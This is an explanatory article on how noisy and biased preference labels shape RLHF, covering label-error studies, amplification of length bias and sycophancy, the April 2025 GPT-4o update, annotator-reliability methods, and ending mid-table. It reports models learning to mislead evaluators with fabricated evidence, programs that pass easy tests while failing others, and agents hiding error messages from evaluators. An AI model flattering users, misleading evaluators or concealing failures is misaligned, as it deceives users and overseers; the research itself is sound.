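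*Human irrationality* (2021) compared several simulated biases and found that treating a biased person as merely noisy caused far more error than switching from one correctly modeled bias to another. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward without seeing a better one farther away. A system that assumed the person had seen both inferred that the nearby reward could not be much worse. A reward model could make the same mistake when annotators overlook factual errors, although both of these studies inferred rewards from actions and did not test comparisons between written answers.

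### What random noise costs in practice

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the damage from errors that aren't tied to a particular quality. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human labels and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters then wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the reward model's scores, added a chosen percentage of errors, and trained the language model on the result with DPO. The language model's win rate is how often the reward model scored its new answers above those it gave before DPO.

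The researchers added errors by reversing labels at random, making choices follow the reward gap less closely (a low β), or adding random amounts to the two scores before comparing them. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

Up to an error rate of about 30%, each increase of ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% errors, with a win rate above 50%, but did harm when the labels were completely random. The factor 1 − 2f explains much of this pattern for reversed labels. Raising errors from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining lead over 50%, while raising them from 40% to 45% removes half of it.

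Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of error at the same rate, and concluded that the error rate matters but the type doesn't. That conclusion applies only to the types they tried. In all three, the chance of an error is either constant or depends on the size of the reward gap, so none of them makes annotators favour long answers over correct ones. The fact-checking example shows that two sets of labels can have the same error rate even though only one reverses the order of the answers. The large reward model was also trained on human labels, so if those annotators had missed factual errors, the experiment would have treated their preferences as correct.

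Stronger regularisation, including a larger penalty for drift, did not generally reduce the damage. Discarding uncertain pairs helped with the two kinds of error that depend on the gap, though the best results came from removing more than half the data. It did not help with random reversals, which are just as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The researchers identified uncertain pairs using the scores they treated as the truth, which a developer would not have.

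Sun and colleagues ran the closest later test, comparing Bradley-Terry training with a simpler classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. They used six base language models and varied the β of simulated annotators from 0.5 to 10, which produced error rates from 38% down to 5%. They used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers, and measured the improvement with a separate reward model that stood in for the truth. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors became common. Developers with noisy labels might therefore gain from changing the training method. But these simulated annotators also erred only according to the reward gap, so the experiment does not show whether a classifier would better handle errors caused by missed facts.

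Later work often repeats Gao and colleagues' most dramatic figure, that ten more percentage points of label errors can lower the win rate by 30 points, without mentioning that this occurred only above a 40% error rate. Gao and colleagues' own abstract omits this condition too. *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure and states that 20% to 40% of preference labels may be wrong. Its method gives each annotator a single probability of being right on every question, so it can't describe someone who judges length well and facts badly.

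## How does training against the learned reward enlarge the error?

When only 30% of annotators check facts, 45% of the labels favour a correct short answer over a wrong long one. A policy trained on those labels may write the correct answer far less than 45% of the time.

The reason is the exponential in the formula for the best policy. With the optimisation pressure η defined as 1 divided by the drift penalty τ, that formula reads

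new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × reward),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For two answers, training multiplies their odds by exp(η × reward gap).

### From 45% of labels to 13% of answers

Suppose a developer fits a reward model to labels on just these two answers. The correct answer gets 45% of the labels, so its learned reward is 0.19 lower than the other answer's. The starting policy writes each answer half the time. The table shows how often the trained policy writes the correct one. The last column shows how often it does so if all annotators notice both qualities but errors reverse a random 20% of their labels.

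| Optimisation pressure η | 30% check facts | 20% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 73% |
| 5 | 28% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 13% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 2% | over 99.99% |

At η = 1 the policy matches the labels. At η = 10, which corresponds to a drift penalty of 0.1, only 13% of its answers are correct. When the label errors are random reversals, however, η = 10 almost eliminates their effect, because most of the labels still favour the correct answer.

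Small differences between groups of annotators matter most when the labels are nearly balanced. If 40% of annotators check facts, 51% of labels favour the correct answer, and the policy at η = 10 writes it 63% of the time. If 35% check, these figures fall to 48% and 34%.

A developer can also optimize against the learned reward without training the policy, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. With four answers, the developer keeps a correct one only if all four are correct, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The size of the gap doesn't affect this result, so a gap of −0.001 would also give 6%.

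In the example, the policy cannot write answers that are both correct and long. If it could, those answers would score highest, and at η = 10 they would become more common than the wrong long ones even if they started out 100 times rarer. A bias towards length does the most harm when the correct answer is short, such as "nobody knows". But an answer cannot both endorse a user's false belief and correct it, so a bias towards agreement always makes corrections less likely.

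### Which traits grow

Agreement with a user's false belief is a form of sycophancy, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. Their result covers any trait. Let g be 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest. Then

change in the trait's share = Cov(g, exp(ηr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the starting policy's answers and Z is the average of exp(ηr). The trait becomes more common exactly when answers that have it get larger exponential weights, on average, than answers that don't. (Shapira and colleagues write β for η, which adds a third meaning to that symbol.)

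If the trait has a starting share p, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. In the example, let the trait be "wrong and long". Its share starts at 0.5, its weight is exp(10 × 0.19), or about 6.7, and the correct answer's weight is 1. Z is their average, about 3.85. The change is 0.25 × 5.7 / 3.85 = 0.37, which takes wrong answers from 50% to 87%.

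Under weak pressure, the change is approximately η × Cov(g, r), so a trait grows if answers that have it score higher on average. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and 1% score 3. Agreement stays above its starting share until η reaches about 2.25, then falls below it because the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing answers. The reverse can also happen, so a reward model that looks safe under weak pressure may not be safe under strong pressure.

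Picking the best of N answers has a similar formula:

change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, and the formula assumes no ties. With N = 4, selection halves the probability of an answer in the middle of the ranking and quadruples the probability of one at the top.

Under the theorem, whether RLHF increases or decreases sycophancy depends on the bias in the comparison data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also stresses this dependence.

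### From biased labels to a reward gap

Optimisation can enlarge a tilt in the reward but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt back to the labels. They look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their measure of bias is

B = average over mixed pairs of log(chance of choosing agreement / chance of choosing correction).

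If the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices exactly and labels are unlimited, B equals the average learned reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. If B is positive, training therefore increases sycophancy, at least when optimization pressure is weak.

B can be negative even when annotators choose agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.1 because a 1% win rate is much further from zero on the log-odds scale than a 60% win rate.

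When the Bradley-Terry model does not fit exactly, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and every choice probability, actual or predicted, lies between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.2 and ε is 0.02, the reward gap could be up to 0.125 smaller than B.

A poor fit can also widen the gap. When the reward model in the example learned from all four kinds of answer, it gave 0.6 points for correctness and 0.9 for length, so the wrong long answer scored 0.3 higher than the correct short one, instead of 0.19 higher. With that gap, about 5% of the policy's answers would be correct at η = 10.

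Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also bias many annotators' choices in the same direction, but they propose an audit and have no measurements yet.

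### Does the tilt appear in real reward models?

Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on factual questions to which a user adds a tentative suggestion or objection. In one question, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

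The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

The researchers then had a different language model write N answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As N increased, sycophancy rose where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell where corrections had scored higher. They also found that a version of a public model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original.

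The selection test is less demanding than it may seem, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. It still shows that a tilt measured on one language model's answers carries over to another's. The size of the tilt is also uncertain, because the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or encouraging tone. In at least one prompt, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, which left little to correct.

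*From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, found a weaker bias in the labels themselves. A language model graded how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

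Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on rewards from an LLM judge, not on these labels. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one version of the judge's instructions emphasised the value and the other its opposite. The table shows how much more often the first version led to inappropriate agreement.

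| Training steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The growing difference fits the theory, but it is small. The final rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. The researchers had also selected values likely to make a judge favour agreement. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions.

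### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

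The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while user ratings score it 3 points above. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.2 points. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the policy writes both equally often before training, then at η = 10 the trained policy writes the flattering answer 12% of the time with the 20% weight and 88% of the time with the 30% weight.

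OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the model.

The people rating these answers had also written the prompts, which is the condition Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. The ratings also came from users judging single answers, and hired annotators comparing pairs might have shown less bias.

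### How a slight preference for length doubled it

The clearest measurements of a surface feature growing during training are older and come from small models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human labels on answers to general questions. Stack's preferences come from votes on technical answers. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse answers.

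| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues obtained the last row by comparing rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, rewards hardly rose for answers of the same length, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

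The preference for longer answers was weakest in WebGPT's labels, yet its reward model tracked length most closely and its answers lengthened the most, so the labels alone don't determine how large the effect is. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. A feature that is easy to learn can thus gain influence while the reward model is training, before the policy is optimised. Stack's answers may have lengthened less because they were already close to the length limit.

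The researchers also trained policies to approach a target length, with no learned reward. LLM judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Such judges may favour long answers, so a win rate does not show that the answers became more useful.

### Do policies learn to mislead evaluators?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

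They trained the first model in two ways, one with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people check code. The table compares human judgements before and after training.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
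|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The outputs contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer self-contradictions. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged correctness less accurately than random guessing would.

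*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts 2026) disputes how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. It reports that the reward models never received the story, so they could not have rewarded the policy for correct answers. The policy received only the story's opening, and by GPT-4o's assessment about 86–88% of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the policy could not learn to answer correctly. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short.

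Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or test the other two rewards. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

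Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in its version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that withholding the story imitates the situation of people who have no time to check a long source.

On that defence, the experiment tests an extreme case in which the source of reward can't check correctness at all. The human results are still good evidence that a policy can become more persuasive under those conditions, but they are weak evidence about training in which the reward model has the relevant information. The one repeated experiment suggests that such training can have the opposite outcome.

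### Hidden failures and needless displays

*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a theory of what happens when evaluators see only part of what an AI agent did. An evaluator judges by apparent reward, the average true reward across the situations that seem possible given what they saw. Some behaviour then looks better than it is, and some looks worse. On average,

apparent reward − true reward = overestimates − underestimates.

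Suppose training finds a policy with at least as much apparent reward as the best policy but less true reward. The left side of the equation is then larger for this policy than for the best one, so its overestimates must be larger, its underestimates smaller, or both. *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Its theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. Under these assumptions, if the policy RLHF prefers is worse than the best one, it must show at least one of the two failures.

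In one of its examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. A visible failure costs 5 points. A hidden failure costs 5 + r, because the user can't fix it promptly. If the evaluator thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability q, silence looks like a loss of q(5 + r). Hiding error messages looks better than showing them when

q < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, training favours hiding errors unless the evaluator's suspicion reaches 83%.

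In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the evaluator readily assumes that no message means success, training favours skipping the installation, which is called deceptive inflation. If the evaluator is sceptical, training favours overjustification, which here means producing a long log to prove the work was done, even though the user would rather not have the clutter.

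Both failures occur in the example of the two answers. An annotator who cannot check facts and gives every answer an even chance of being correct values the wrong long answer at 2.5 points, when its true value is 1, and the correct short answer at 1.5, when its true value is 3. Switching from the correct answer to the wrong one therefore replaces an underestimated answer with an overestimated one.

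### What limits the effect

A larger drift penalty limits how large any tilt can grow. Tripling it in the two-answer example lowers η from 10 to 3.3 and raises the share of correct answers from 13% to 35%. When Singhal and colleagues tripled theirs, WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, but the learned reward also fell, and LLM judges preferred the longer answers 55% of the time. On RLCD, the larger penalty did not shorten the answers. Because the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, it restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones.

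A starting policy that already assigns high probability to the right answer also changes less, because p(1 − p) is small. If 99% of its answers are correct at the start, 94% still are at η = 10, but only 25% would be at η = 30. The claim by Shapira and colleagues that such confidence effectively eliminates amplification therefore holds only under moderate pressure.

They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from growing:

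penalty = (1/η) log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative.

The same calculation gives a penalty of 0.19 points for the wrong long answer, which cancels its lead, so the policy would stay at 50% correct. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector for the unwanted trait, and strong training could exploit the detector's mistakes too.

A reward that tracks correctness helps more, because training against it makes right answers more common. When Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. But a reward that checks only part of the task can still produce misleading errors. Models rewarded for passing the two easiest tests learned to write wrong programs that also passed the three to five tests evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full test suite, while the starting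 model's program for the same problem passed 58% but typically failed an evaluator's first test.

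## Can annotators' reliability be estimated when the right answers are unknown?

A developer who knew each annotator's accuracy could give the better annotators more weight, but preference datasets contain no answer key. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate accuracy without one, using the example of anaesthetists who had judged whether patients were fit for a general anaesthetic. Their method estimates the true labels from the votes, scores each annotator against those estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats.

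### One round with three annotators

Suppose three annotators compare the same 100 pairs of answers. They all agree on 50 pairs. On the rest, one annotator disagrees with the other two: annotator 1 on 10 pairs, annotator 2 on 15 and annotator 3 on 25. If we use the majority's choice as a first guess at the right answer, their estimated accuracies are 90%, 85% and 75%.

The method then weights each vote by the log-odds of that annotator's accuracy, which gives weights of 2.20, 1.73 and 1.10 for annotators 1, 2 and 3. When annotator 3 disagrees with the other two, they have a 94% chance of being right, but when annotator 1 disagrees with the other two, their chance is only 65%. The method completes one round by scoring the annotators against these probabilities instead of the simple majority.

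| | Score against the majority | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 90% | 89% | 93% |
| Annotator 2 | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| Annotator 3 | 75% | 70% | 67% |

The first scores are too high for the weaker annotators because their own votes help decide the majority. By the end, annotator 1 has a 64% chance of being right when the other two both disagree with annotator 1, so the method uses annotator 1's answer instead of the majority's on those ten pairs.

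Agreement can reveal accuracy here because of a simple relation. If two annotators are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and make their mistakes independently, their agreement rate a₁₂ satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Three annotators give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. In the example, annotators 1 and 2 agree on 75% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 65%, and 2 and 3 on 60%, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75, and p₁ is 93%. Two annotators give only one equation for two unknowns, so a good annotator paired with a poor one looks the same as two mediocre ones.

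The full method replaces the single accuracy with a table of error rates, C(t, k), for the chance that an annotator gives label k when the true label is t. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels with three values: first answer better, second answer better, and tie. For each pair, they compute

chance that the true label is t ∝ π(t) × product of C(t, label given) over the annotators,

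where π(t) is how common t is overall. They then re-estimate each C from these chances. Every round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, though the process can settle on a solution that is not the best one available.

### Adding difficulty and honesty

Dawid and Skene's method treats all items as equally hard. An annotator who happened to receive the hardest pairs would disagree with colleagues more often and get a lower score. GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds a number for each item:

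P(annotator j labels item x correctly) = σ(ability of j × ease of x).

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an ease of 1.5, but only 55% of the time if the ease is 0.1. Because ease is always positive, difficulty can lower a competent annotator's accuracy to 50% but never below it. GLAD can therefore model questions that leave people guessing, but not questions that mislead them, such as one where a false answer sounds more expert than the true one.

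Both methods estimate which answer is better, but not by how much. Crowd-BT, published by Xi Chen and colleagues in 2013, combines the estimation of reliability with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each annotator a probability h of labelling honestly. If Δ is the reward gap between A and B,

P(j chooses A over B) = h σ(Δ) + (1 − h) σ(−Δ).

The likelihood of a dataset is the product of these terms over all the labels, and the method estimates the rewards and the values of h by maximizing it. An h of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, an h of 0.5 means the labels carry no information, and an h of 0 means the annotator reverses every choice. An annotator with an h of 0 is as useful as one with an h of 1, because the developer can flip the reversed labels.

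Because h describes flip noise, a value below 1 implies that an annotator makes regular mistakes even when one answer is far better. A low reliability scale β does not imply this. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that h suits careless or malicious crowdworkers but not LLM judges, which rarely reverse their choices on purpose and differ mainly in how small a difference in quality they can detect.

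### A reliability scale for every judge

Xu and colleagues therefore give each judge k its own reliability scale, which they write as γ:

P(k chooses A over B) = σ(β_k (s_A − s_B)).

Here s is the quality of a whole language model, since the aim is to rank models from the choices of many LLM judges. The method estimates all the scores and scales together, without human labels.

The judges' choices provably determine the models' scores and the judges' scales, β, up to two adjustments. We can add a constant to every score, or multiply every score by a positive number a and divide every β by a, without changing the probability of any choice. Requiring the scores to add up to 0 settles the constant, and requiring the logarithms of the scales to add up to 0 settles a. If one judge's choices imply a gap of 2 between two models and another's imply a gap of 1, the first judge is twice as reliable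 as the second, but whether both are good or both are poor remains unknown.

The number a can also be negative, so reversing the whole ranking and giving every judge a negative β predicts exactly the same choices. Xu and colleagues rule this out by requiring every β to be positive, which assumes that no judge is worse than chance. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that, under mild assumptions, even weak judges' yes-or-no scores are enough to identify the true ranking, but scores with three or more levels are not.

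Xu and colleagues simulated judges of unequal reliability and fitted both their judge-aware model and the ordinary one to 500 datasets per setting. The judge-aware model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The ordinary model's intervals contained them less often, and the shortfall grew with the number of comparisons.

More labels can make the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's confidence interval less likely to contain the true gap between two models. Suppose the true gap is 2, and two judges, one with β = 2 and the other with β = 0.5, each supply half the labels. Together they choose the better model 86% of the time, so the estimated gap is 1.79. As labels are added, the interval narrows around this low estimate. It includes 2 about 88% of the time with 100 labels, about 34% with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

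This failure affects the size of the gaps between models more than the models' order. Xu and colleagues' simulated judges received pairs at random, so with enough data the ordinary Bradley-Terry model would still rank the simulated models correctly, despite its bad intervals.

Real comparisons are less balanced, so weights can change the order. Xu and colleagues used ten LLM judges to rank 20 models on answers from Chatbot Arena and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.9955 with estimated reliabilities and 0.9699 without them, equivalent to three and twenty swaps between neighbours, respectively.

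The weighted ranking put GPT-4 first, and the unweighted one put it third, behind two versions of Claude. Xu and colleagues cite this as a correction, but GPT-4's weighted score (0.728) is nearly tied with the next model's (0.725). They also report slightly narrower confidence intervals with weights (0.264 on average, compared with 0.278). But the weighted scores are closer together, so their intervals are wider relative to the distance between the top and bottom scores (20% of it, compared with 14%).

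### What the newer methods gain

Several other recent methods also estimate reliability from the labels alone. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose BBQ, in which each annotator judges properly with probability q and tosses a coin otherwise:

P(choose A over B) = q σ(Δ) + (1 − q)/2.

This is Crowd-BT with h = (1 + q)/2, except that h cannot fall below one half. The fitting procedure is the main new part. It adds prior assumptions about q and the scores and improves the fit at every step. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), Qian, Sun and colleagues present BT-σ, which divides the gap by a number for each LLM judge. The inverse of that number is the judge's β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* also estimates a β for each crowdworker and proves that its fitting method converges.

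Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, uses the Dawid-Skene estimates to relabel a preference dataset before training a policy on it. It also gives more weight to pairs on which the reliable annotators agree. *PEBS* estimates a slope and an offset for each person's ratings on a 0–100 scale. The slope measures how strongly their scores respond to the learned reward, and the offset measures how generously they rate overall.

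| Method | Estimate for each annotator or judge | Data | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-aware ranking | Reliability scale β | LLM judges ranking language models | Correlation with human ranking of 20 models: 0.970 → 0.996 |
| BBQ | Chance of judging instead of guessing | People comparing images or chatbots | Same top item in 99% of resamples on one image dataset, compared with 85% for Crowd-BT |
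| BT-σ | Inverse of β | Eight LLM judges on summaries and dialogue | Correlation with human scores: 0.49 → 0.51 and 0.58 → 0.60 |
| *Finding the Signal in the Spam* | β | Real and simulated crowdsourcing | Beat several baselines, and withstood spammers and adversarial workers |
| RGPO | Table of error rates | MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2: 35.6% → 38.3% |
| PEBS | Slope and offset of ratings | 1,394 people in PRISM | Typical error in predicting ratings: 25.5 → 23.3 points |

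Most of BBQ's tests measure stability rather than accuracy, since they compare each method's results with its own ranking from the full dataset. The best check of its accuracy used compressed images compared by raters who had not been screened for quality. The original reference image should have ranked first, and BBQ was the only one of three methods to put it there. With screened raters, all three methods found the same top item in about 99% of resamples, so there was little to gain from estimating rater quality.

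A developer could get about the same improvement as BT-σ by choosing the right judge. On summaries, the equally weighted panel of eight judges reached an average correlation of 0.494 with human scores, and BT-σ's weighted panel reached 0.505. The best single judge on the panel, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. The weights are still useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which judge is best.

RGPO's figure in the table comes from training a Llama model with DPO on MultiPref, with an LLM judge grading the answers and adjusting for length. Part of the gain may come from discarding contested pairs rather than from estimating annotators' reliability. The Dawid-Skene step raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, and Huang and colleagues drop ties before training. When they removed the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence, they got about half of RGPO's improvement on Arena-Hard,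 a benchmark of difficult requests, but only a fifth on AlpacaEval 2. A closer test would be to remove the same number of pairs, chosen by simply counting disagreements.

PEBS can't change which of two answers a rater is predicted to prefer, as long as the rater's slope is positive. Its accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without the correction. Much of its gain came from the offsets, which appear even if the learned rewards are shuffled at random. An offset helps predict a rating but cancels out when the same person compares two answers.

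### How much data an estimate needs

Dreher and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their 2024 KDD paper, *Estimated Judge Reliabilities for Weighted Bradley-Terry-Luce Are Not Reliable*. Small samples are one reason to expect this. Suppose an annotator is right 70% of the time and has labelled 20 pairs. Even with a perfect answer key, the measured accuracy would commonly fall between 50% and 90%. The corresponding weights run from 0 to 2.2, so chance alone could cause this annotator's votes to be ignored or weighted heavily.

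The newer studies show the same weakness. Huang and colleagues found a tail of MultiPref annotators with reliability below 0.4, and traced it mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. The 227 annotators averaged about 184 labels each, but the work was unevenly spread. Crowd-BT did badly in Aczel and colleagues' largest test of mixed-quality raters, and they think the likely reason is that most of the crowdworkers made fewer than 40 comparisons. BBQ also needed several raters and many comparisons from each before it could distinguish reliable raters from unreliable ones.

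Shrinkage, the technique behind PEBS, limits the damage by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average:

estimate = ω × own score + (1 − ω) × average score, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

τ² is the variance of true scores between people (this τ is unrelated to the drift penalty), and V is the sampling variance of one person's score. Suppose annotators average 65% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one of them scores 40%. After 10 labels, ω is 0.31 and the estimate is 57%, and after 184 labels, ω is 0.89 and the estimate is 43%. Shrinkage stops a developer from dismissing someone over a few unlucky labels, but it leaves a real spammer with some influence until enough labels accumulate.

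Weighting annotators by poor estimates of their reliability may be worse than weighting them equally. In *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) studied peer review in which chairs weight reviewers but may misjudge how competent each one is. In many of their simulations, adding reviewers helped more than adding chairs. A developer with a small budget might likewise do better to buy more labels than to estimate weights from the existing ones.

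Most preference datasets make estimation even harder because they contain only one label per pair. Dawid and Skene's method can't estimate reliability from such data, since there is no other label for the same pair to compare each one with. The ranking methods still work without repeated pairs because each language model takes part in many comparisons. For reward modelling, the developer can compare an annotator's labels with the predictions of a reward model trained on everyone's labels. The annotator's score then measures agreement with the reward model, including agreement with any preference for length the model has learned.

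Many datasets, including HelpSteer2, also omit annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in HelpSteer2's list of scores as if it were a person. The estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across six positions, and scores were consistently higher in some positions than in others. These differences could reflect differences between the pairs rather than the people, because answers have different numbers of annotators, so later positions cover a different set of answers. Demographic information is a poor substitute for identities. *PEBS* tested six characteristics in PRISM, including age, education and politics. The only clear association was between gender and the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

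### When most annotators share a blind spot

All these methods infer accuracy from agreement, which indicates accuracy only if people make their mistakes independently. In the earlier group, 30% of annotators check facts and the rest judge by length. If many of them label each pair, and every pair sets a correct short answer against a wrong long one, fact-checkers choose the correct answer 88% of the time and the others choose it 27% of the time. The majority usually favours the wrong answer. Dawid and Skene's method takes the majority's choices as its first guesses, so it estimates the fact-checkers' accuracy at 12% and the others' at 73%.

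Further rounds make this worse. An accuracy of 12% has log-odds of −2, so the method counts a fact-checker's vote for the correct answer as strong evidence against it. If three fact-checkers vote for the correct answer and seven other annotators vote for the wrong one, the method puts the probability that the wrong answer is better close to 1.

Methods that forbid negative weights would give the fact-checkers zero weight instead. The remaining labels would favour the wrong answer by 73% to 27%, and the wrong answer's lead in learned reward would grow from 0.19 to 1.00 points. At an optimisation pressure of η = 10, the policy would write the correct answer less than 0.01% of the time, compared with 13% when everyone's labels counted equally.

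Further analysis of these labels would not reveal the error, because the votes are just as likely if the correct answers are reversed and the fact-checkers are wrong as if the fact-checkers are right. This is the same ambiguity as the negative a in Xu and colleagues' theorem. Researchers usually resolve it by assuming that most annotators are better than chance, which is false for these pairs.

The outcome can be quite different in a dataset with other kinds of pairs. The table shows how often each type of annotator agrees with another annotator chosen at random.

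| | Only correct-short against wrong-long | All six pairings equally often |
|---|---|---|
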